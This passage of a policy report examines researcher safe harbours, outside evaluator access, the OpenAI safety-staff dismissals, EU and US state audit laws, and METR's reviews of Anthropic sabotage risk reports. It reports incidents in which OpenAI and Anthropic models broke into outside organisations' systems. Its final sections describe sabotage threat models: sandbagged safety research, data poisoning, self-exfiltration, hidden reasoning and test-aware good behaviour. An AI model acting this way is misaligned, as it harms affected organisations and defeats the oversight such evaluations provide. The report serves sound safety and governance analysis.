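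All six developers prohibited harmful uses, and most had some system for detecting them. Harrington and Vermeulen thought that suspensions were fairly rare, which suggests that many researchers break the terms without consequence. But researchers can't rely on this when they plan a two-year project. Few developers had an adequate appeals process, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of any process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

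The safe harbours were weak. Four of the six developers paid outsiders who reported security faults, but Harrington and Vermeulen found that only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised legal protection for good-faith security research. They could not tell whether any developer's process for reporting safety problems included a safe harbour.

One encouraging precedent came in 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere supplied models for a large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference. The organisers gave participants access with high rate limits and no bans for inappropriate prompts. This shows that developers can turn off automatic bans for testers when they want to, although the event used secure laptops and had its own procedure for reporting flaws, which made it much easier to control than testing by thousands of researchers at home.

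Harrington and Vermeulen recommended subsidised access, fast appeals for researchers and better safe harbours. They also wanted governments to create an access programme run by an independent intermediary. Of these proposals, the programme would do the most to prevent developers from choosing which researchers examine their models.

### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. Under the first, the legal safe harbour, a developer would not take or threaten legal action against anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the tests. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher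 had acted in good faith.

The researcher would have duties too. She would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for the agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. If she came across other people's data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies. The protection would cover testing for any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, including racist abuse in Zulu.

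Their most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. In early 2024 Anthropic and Meta offered protection for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" over whether someone was acting in good faith. Researchers couldn't rely on that protection, because the company could withdraw it after seeing their results.

A company can give up its own right to sue a researcher, but it cannot protect them from prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain material, particularly images, even for a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such testing. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for protecting safety research to US policymakers.

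The second proposed promise, the technical safe harbour, would deal with account suspensions. A developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because it was against the company's interests. It would review requests for access independently and quickly, hear appeals openly, and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

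Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One is for universities, public bodies or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for their misuse. For example, the university would check the Zulu project before it began, and a moderator who saw thousands of abusive requests could trace them to the university. They cite a precedent from social media, where the University of Michigan acted as intermediary for research on Meta's user data. The other is to let developers suspend accounts as they do now, but with a fair appeal afterwards, ideally to independent reviewers.

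Developers would give up very little by making the legal promise, since few would want the publicity of suing a professor. The technical promise would take more work because someone has to read the applications and appeals. Universities may also hesitate to take responsibility for what their researchers do with the access. But the technical promise probably matters more to most academics, because they are more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit.

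### How to tell researchers from impostors

Developers have good reason to be careful, because someone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher and may make the same requests a researcher would. Harrington and Vermeulen accept that malicious users and safety researchers look the same to developers. If claiming to do research were enough to turn off the safeguards, malicious users would make that claim too.

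Longpre and colleagues reply that their legal safe harbour depends on what people do, not who they say they are. Someone who found a jailbreak and used it to commit fraud, or published it at once without telling the company, would have broken the rules and get no protection. The company or a court could decide afterwards whether someone had broken the rules. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because the question of protection only arises once the conduct is known.

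Judging people after the fact works less well for accounts, because it doesn't undo the harm if an impostor has already obtained instructions for making a pathogen. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from impostors is the main difficulty, so they want approval in advance or appeals after a suspension. Appeals add little danger because the account stays closed until someone has checked it. Advance approval is riskier, though an outside body reviews the person and the project first.

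They also argue that strict enforcement can deter honest researchers, who stop when the terms forbid something, but not malicious users, so the public may hear less about weaknesses that criminals already exploit. This is a good argument for protecting researchers, though not for monitoring accounts less. The right balance between protection and enforcement probably depends on the subject of the test. Someone posing as a researcher who gets a chatbot to write abuse in Zulu has gained almost nothing he couldn't write himself, whereas expert help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. A developer could reasonably offer broad protection for tests of bias and require advance approval for tests involving pathogens.

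### Safe harbours since 2024

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which tests were covered. OpenAI's security page invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, wording that suits people who test server security better than people who study racism in models.

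In April 2024 HackerOne, a company that runs fault-reporting programmes for other organisations, asked the US Department of Justice to consider a policy against charging people who find safety and security problems in AI models. That October, HackerOne (2024) praised the department for supporting protection for them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the department was exploring protection under the anti-hacking law for people who disclose AI flaws.

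In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that organisations can use to authorise tests of their AI systems and protect the testers legally. CyberScoop reports that it is meant for research on AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security. Harrington and Vermeulen had found that the developers' own policies left a gap in protection for research beyond ordinary security. With a common text, researchers would also not have to study different rules for each company.

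HackerOne's guidance on its older safe harbour for security research gives an idea of the exclusions. HackerOne does not count research for extortion as good faith, and it tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If a researcher and a company disagree about good faith, HackerOne tells them to look to common best practices in security research. That is fairer than leaving the decision to the company alone, but the guidance doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. This standard also works less well for tests of bias or persuasion, because people don't broadly agree on good practice there as they do in security.

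A standard text protects a researcher only at organisations that adopt it. HackerOne earns money from companies that run such programmes, so it has an interest in promoting the idea and little power to impose it. The Hiroshima Code only encouraged developers to consider rewards for reporting faults. A researcher in 2026 still needs to check before testing whether the developer's promise covers safety as well as security, who decides what good faith means, and whether the promise protects her account.

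### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Outside evaluators also depend on the company's staff, who have signed confidentiality agreements and can lose their jobs if they share too much. The problem became public when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work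 on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no details of what each person had done.

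The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*,

 the main claim is that none of them believed they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that OpenAI was still developing its internal rules during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules as they stood. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "Talking to METR was my job."

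The other two describe different circumstances. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

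The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the policies or said which information the three mishandled, and confidentiality may limit what it can say. The three have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can act in good faith during a chaotic investigation and still break a rule about confidential information. But if OpenAI was writing the rules as the work went on, it is less likely that all of them were clear.

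Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR was among the evaluators in the company's first phase of embedded assessments in November. Korbak and colleagues also feared that staff would become afraid to talk openly to evaluators. This is harder to check, because an employee who says less in an interview leaves no record of what they held back. In their letter, they therefore ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whichever side is right about the dismissals.

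### What whistleblower law covers

In June 2024, long before this dispute, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for more transparency and stronger safeguards for whistleblowers. They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Whistleblower laws have traditionally protected people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried AI staff in 2024 was legal.

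California, where OpenAI is based, has since filled part of this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law bars developers from preventing these employees from reporting, or punishing them for reporting, a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to act.

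An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list. SB 53 would protect an employee who took evidence of a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but it might not protect one who gave the same evidence to METR, even if METR was better able to understand it. These provisions do not protect academics who test a model from outside, because they are not the developer's employees.

The law also fits the OpenAI dispute badly. Korbak says he was doing his job when he talked to METR, and he doesn't claim to have been blowing the whistle. Most of what an evaluator needs from staff is ordinary information, such as an explanation of a log file or the name of the person who approved a test. Such conversations rarely reveal a catastrophic danger or a crime, so the employee's protection depends mainly on the company's own rules. A written agreement between the developer and the evaluator on which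 staff may discuss which subjects would protect both of them better than a whistleblower law.

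## Audit and access duties in law, 2025 to 2028

Legal duties have begun to replace the voluntary arrangements of 2023 and 2024. The European Commission can now demand access to general-purpose models. Illinois has become the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, but not to undergo audits. None of these laws gives academics a right to examine a frontier model, although EU law gives researchers a comparable right to examine large online platforms.

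### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules for these developers cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by red teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not require outside evaluators, and its preamble mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives.

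The Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, which on paper could go as far as white-box access. The Commission has no duty to publish its findings. It also decides when to inspect, so a developer could go years without an inspection.

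The European Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information also risks a fine. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026).

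The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change that date. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. Those rules concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, not the general-purpose models on which such systems may be built.

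### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 provides for outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed it that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the EU AI Act, but they have to show their compliance in another way.

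Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and adequate information security. The developer chooses them and justifies the choice to the AI Office. The developer must also give them appropriate access, information and time. The Code leaves "appropriate" open, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their own levels of access.

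A developer can forgo outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full risk assessment. This makes sense for minor updates, but the developer itself makes the comparison. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. I expect few people to meet a demanding developer's security terms at short notice, so the second exception could apply often.

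Under a separate provision for models already on the market, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. They publish their criteria for selecting applicants. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

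This comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, including protection for accounts. But it covers only people whom the developer has admitted, and only for work on systemic risks, so it doesn't protect someone testing a chatbot from an ordinary account.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers send the Office a report on each model and attach the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. They publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information first.

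### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview that leading developers had to answer questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies.

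In October she said that the requests also dealt with "external evaluation". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face incident and to another that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. A signatory that had skipped outside evaluation would presumably now have to explain why.

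*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's models were in an internal test. If the Act doesn't cover such tests, the Commission will have the least power over models still in internal testing, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

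As of early December, the only enforcement on the public record seems to be requests for information. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it would be recruiting from the same small pool as developers and nonprofits.

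### How the Digital Services Act gives researchers access

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already gives academics a right to company data. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give "vetted researchers" access to internal data for studying systemic risks, such as effects on elections or on children's health.

The researcher applies to a national regulator rather than to the platform. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. She must also explain why she needs the data and promise to publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security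 or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

The procedure for internal data has been open only since October 2025, so there is little experience of it. Researchers have used a simpler right to public data for longer, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

This model solves two problems that Longpre and colleagues found in the developers' own programmes. The company does not choose the researchers, and it cannot reject one because it dislikes the research question. The 15-day objection also lets the company raise security concerns without giving it a veto.

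The Digital Services Act covers services, not AI models as such. A researcher could probably use it to study a chatbot built into a designated social network. The Act could also cover a chatbot's search function if the Commission designated that function as a very large search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search in 2025. Even then, Article 40 gives researchers data about the service and its risks, while only regulators can require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Nothing in the article clearly entitles a researcher to fine-tune a model or read its activations, and it does not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

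### California and New York

California's SB 53 (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025) came into force in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

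The framework must describe the company's approach to "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. With each new frontier model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators took part. A company could comply by writing that no outsider was involved. This duty is slightly stronger than the Seoul commitment to explain outsiders' role "if at all", because the state can enforce it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

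An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. To meet opposition, legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

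New York's legislature aligned the final version of its RAISE Act with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill had originally required third-party audits. An earlier text from the New York State Senate would also have made developers keep records of their tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The final version contains neither requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

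The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Companies must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and each later violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may also add reporting and publication requirements. The office could perhaps use that power to make companies disclose more about their outside evaluators, but it seems doubtful that the office could impose the audits that the legislature removed from the bill.

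### What Illinois will require

Illinois kept an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), usually called SB 315. The state's Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act covers the same large frontier developers as California's law and requires nearly the same framework and reports. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

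The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Auditors do not need a licence, and the state does not approve the choice of auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether large amounts of free model access, such as METR receives, would count.

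Illinois's rules on auditor independence are looser than those in the Digital Services Act, which also requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. Under the Act, auditors may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and the platform must replace them after ten years. Illinois has neither rule, so an auditor could keep the same client indefinitely, which is the kind of dependence that worried Brundage and colleagues.

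The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. In the earlier example of a model that scored 45% on a cyberattack test, just short of the 50% that would trigger stronger safeguards, the auditor could read the full test records and check that the score was right, that nobody left out a higher one, and that the right people reviewed the result. It is less clear whether the auditor could run the test again, because "materials" may not include the model.

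The audit should arguably include testing the model. It covers the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duty, and that section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may reasonably need to test a model to check whether the company's safety claims about it are misleading. A developer could reply that the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and that an auditor can judge this from the records.

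The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the kinds of information reviewed. This explanation gives readers an account of the access behind the conclusion, which Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024.

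Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives the auditor no right to object to the redactions or to publish separately.

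State officials might see no more of the audit report than the public does. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access "with redactions". But it also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes have one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, and the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit. The gap is still strange, given that regulators receive the complete audit report under the Digital Services Act.

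In Illinois, a developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework, so a critical audit could give the attorney general evidence for a case. These penalties are small compared with those under the AI Act, where a company with $20 billion in revenue would risk up to $600 million. The Illinois law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

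### Models below the threshold

All three state laws define a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold, and some of the best models may now fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws count later training as well as the original run, and Kaplan's comparison appears to do the same, according to a clarification from Anthropic's staff cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

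Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But its framework, and therefore the Illinois audit, would have to cover only the models above that threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers most of the others. California has a way to correct the problem, because its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but the updates would take effect only if the legislature acted on them.

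| | Who is covered | Who checks | Access | What the public sees | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for systemic risk | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | No duty to publish the Commission's evaluations | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall of the model |
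| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Developers that sign | Independent evaluators the developer selects, with two exceptions | "Appropriate" access before release; free access to some versions afterwards | A summary, where necessary for dealing with systemic risks | None of its own; the AI Act applies |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million EU users | Annual auditors; researchers whom a regulator approves | Internal data on systemic risks | Redacted audit reports; researchers' results | Up to 6% of turnover |
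| California SB 53, January 2026 | Large frontier developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | No outside check required | None for outsiders | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | As in California | No outside check required | None for outsiders | As in California, in more detail | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
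| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | An auditor the developer hires each year | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Objections to mandatory audits

The shortage of auditors has shaped these laws more than anything else. In an earlier analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said it had put off audits until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. The EU Code excuses developers who can't find anyone qualified. The usual reply is that firms won't train auditors until somebody has to hire them, and I find this a persuasive reason to legislate early. Illinois gave the market about 18 months' notice, but that doesn't ensure the first audits will be good. The state calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", and none yet exist for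 frontier AI. It also has no exemption for companies that can't find a competent auditor, so they may hire a poor one.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California raised its threshold to that figure from $100 million before passing SB 53, and Illinois adopted the higher figure. Engineers' time may cost more than the auditor's fee, but the burden is limited because the Illinois audit is annual and does not delay individual releases. As a result, a dangerous model could be on sale for months before an auditor looks at the records.

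Developers also worry about leaks, and METR's security incidents give them some reason to. Illinois addresses this risk with on-site review, limits on copying, confidentiality terms and redactions. These protections seem generous enough that uninformative published reports are a greater danger than leaks.

A more basic complaint is that the company writes the standard for its own audit. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were vague, and an auditor will find few deviations from a framework like that. The law limits the company's discretion by requiring the framework to cover ten topics, requiring the company to publicly justify any material change, and making misleading statements a violation in themselves. Auditors will probably be better at catching a company that hid a test result than at judging whether its tests were good enough.

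State AI laws also conflict with federal policy, and an executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order cannot repeal state laws, though Congress can override them. The three states share most of their definitions, and a single framework could satisfy all of them, so the emerging "patchwork" of state laws that Levi and colleagues describe is fairly uniform for now. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* shows that the audit requirement is the main exception.

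Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if that standard includes independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could still pass a weaker law that displaces the Illinois one entirely. It could also require audits itself. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", as a sign that the idea is under consideration.

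### Whether academics gain a right of access

None of the laws on frontier models gives academic researchers access to other developers' models. New York exempts accredited universities in the state from the RAISE Act when they do AI research, but this only relieves them of duties as developers. California's law provides for a plan for a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, if the state funds it. That could help academics who work on open models.

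All three states make it slightly easier for a developer to give outsiders access to a model. Providing a model mainly so that outsiders can evaluate it does not count as deploying it, and Illinois extends this exception to research. A developer can therefore share an unreleased model with a university without first publishing a transparency report, though it can still refuse to share the model.

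In the EU, an academic could apply under a signatory's published criteria, which leaves the selection to the developer, or the Commission could appoint her as one of its experts and set the questions. She can also send evidence from her own tests to the AI Office through its public complaint channel, described as open to any person or organisation. The Office could then use its powers to examine the model, but it would not have to, and she would have no right to see the results.

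## The first published outside reviews and the standards drawn up for them, October 2025 to August 2026

The first detailed outside reviews of a frontier developer's risk reports came out before any law required them. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three documents from Anthropic, then published its own assessment of AI agents inside four companies. METR saw confidential evidence and published its criticisms, which it had no right to do after testing GPT-4 in 2023. Over the same months, evaluators and researchers drew up the first standards for such work.

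### October 2025: the pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for duties it might later take on under its safety framework. It released the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR.

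Anthropic's case rested on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. Anthropic then applied these claims to nine ways a model might do damage, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning the data used to train later models, or copying itself off the company's machines.

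METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave METR. METR received the full, unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic staff answered questions in writing and on calls, and the company let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. The work took about ten weeks, from 20 August to late October.

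METR began with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it wanted Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had modified the model to quietly do worse on dangerous tasks. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's reasoning text would look misleadingly innocent. METR asked Anthropic to show its answers to Anthropic staff, who might notice a mistake, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. METR had interviewed only one by the time it published, which is a weak check, though that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

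The checklist led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to make its reasoning look innocent may also learn to hide what it is doing. METR asked for details, which a reader with only the public documents would hardly have known to do. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

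METR still relied on Anthropic to investigate its own answer honestly. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model. METR acknowledged that it had to take many claims on trust and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its evidence. Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning was about complex tasks, and METR pointed out that deciding to behave well during a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. If so, Anthropic's tests of the model's goals could be less informative than they looked. METR did not think this changed the overall conclusion, mostly because the model's abilities were so limited.

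An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, although METR also found some new ones. The public therefore got a better report from Anthropic, but learned less about how good the original had been.

### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to remove from the report. METR considered four things:

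- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much of it;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in openness;
- whether any of the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions in the pilot report were small. They covered details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text and cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR accepted both reasons and thought that publishing the missing details would have done little for safety or transparency, or even done some harm.

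Some of the removed text mattered to METR's conclusions. Anthropic had cut its evidence that neither Opus 4 nor Opus 4.1 was dramatically more capable than the model before it. METR did not ask Anthropic to publish the figures, but recommended summarizing what they were. The final report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Readers still cannot check the estimate, but they know that METR relied on it.

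Government evaluators have been working on the same problem for their own reports. UK AISI summarises a post in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive details such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons and information about jailbreaks. In that summary, the reasons for secrecy are to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of training data. METR's third criterion also gives weight to the company's commercial interests, which is probably unavoidable when the company supplies the evidence voluntarily.

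These criteria have a serious gap, because they cover only text that the company wrote into its report and then removed. A company could get a good verdict on its redactions by leaving awkward material out of the draft from the start. In its next review, METR noted that it had not considered whether Anthropic should have published information that Anthropic had shared only in private correspondence.

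### March 2026: the report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic argued in its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, that the model's misaligned actions posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of catastrophe. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend.) Anthropic sent METR the report on 11 February 2026, received a draft review two weeks later, and returned a revised report on 3 March.

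This time METR published a review of each version, so readers could see what had changed. It removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the later review because of Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the February version, since that version is the report as METR received it.

According to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff saw the full text of the report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. They also asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion but thought several of the claims behind it were weak.

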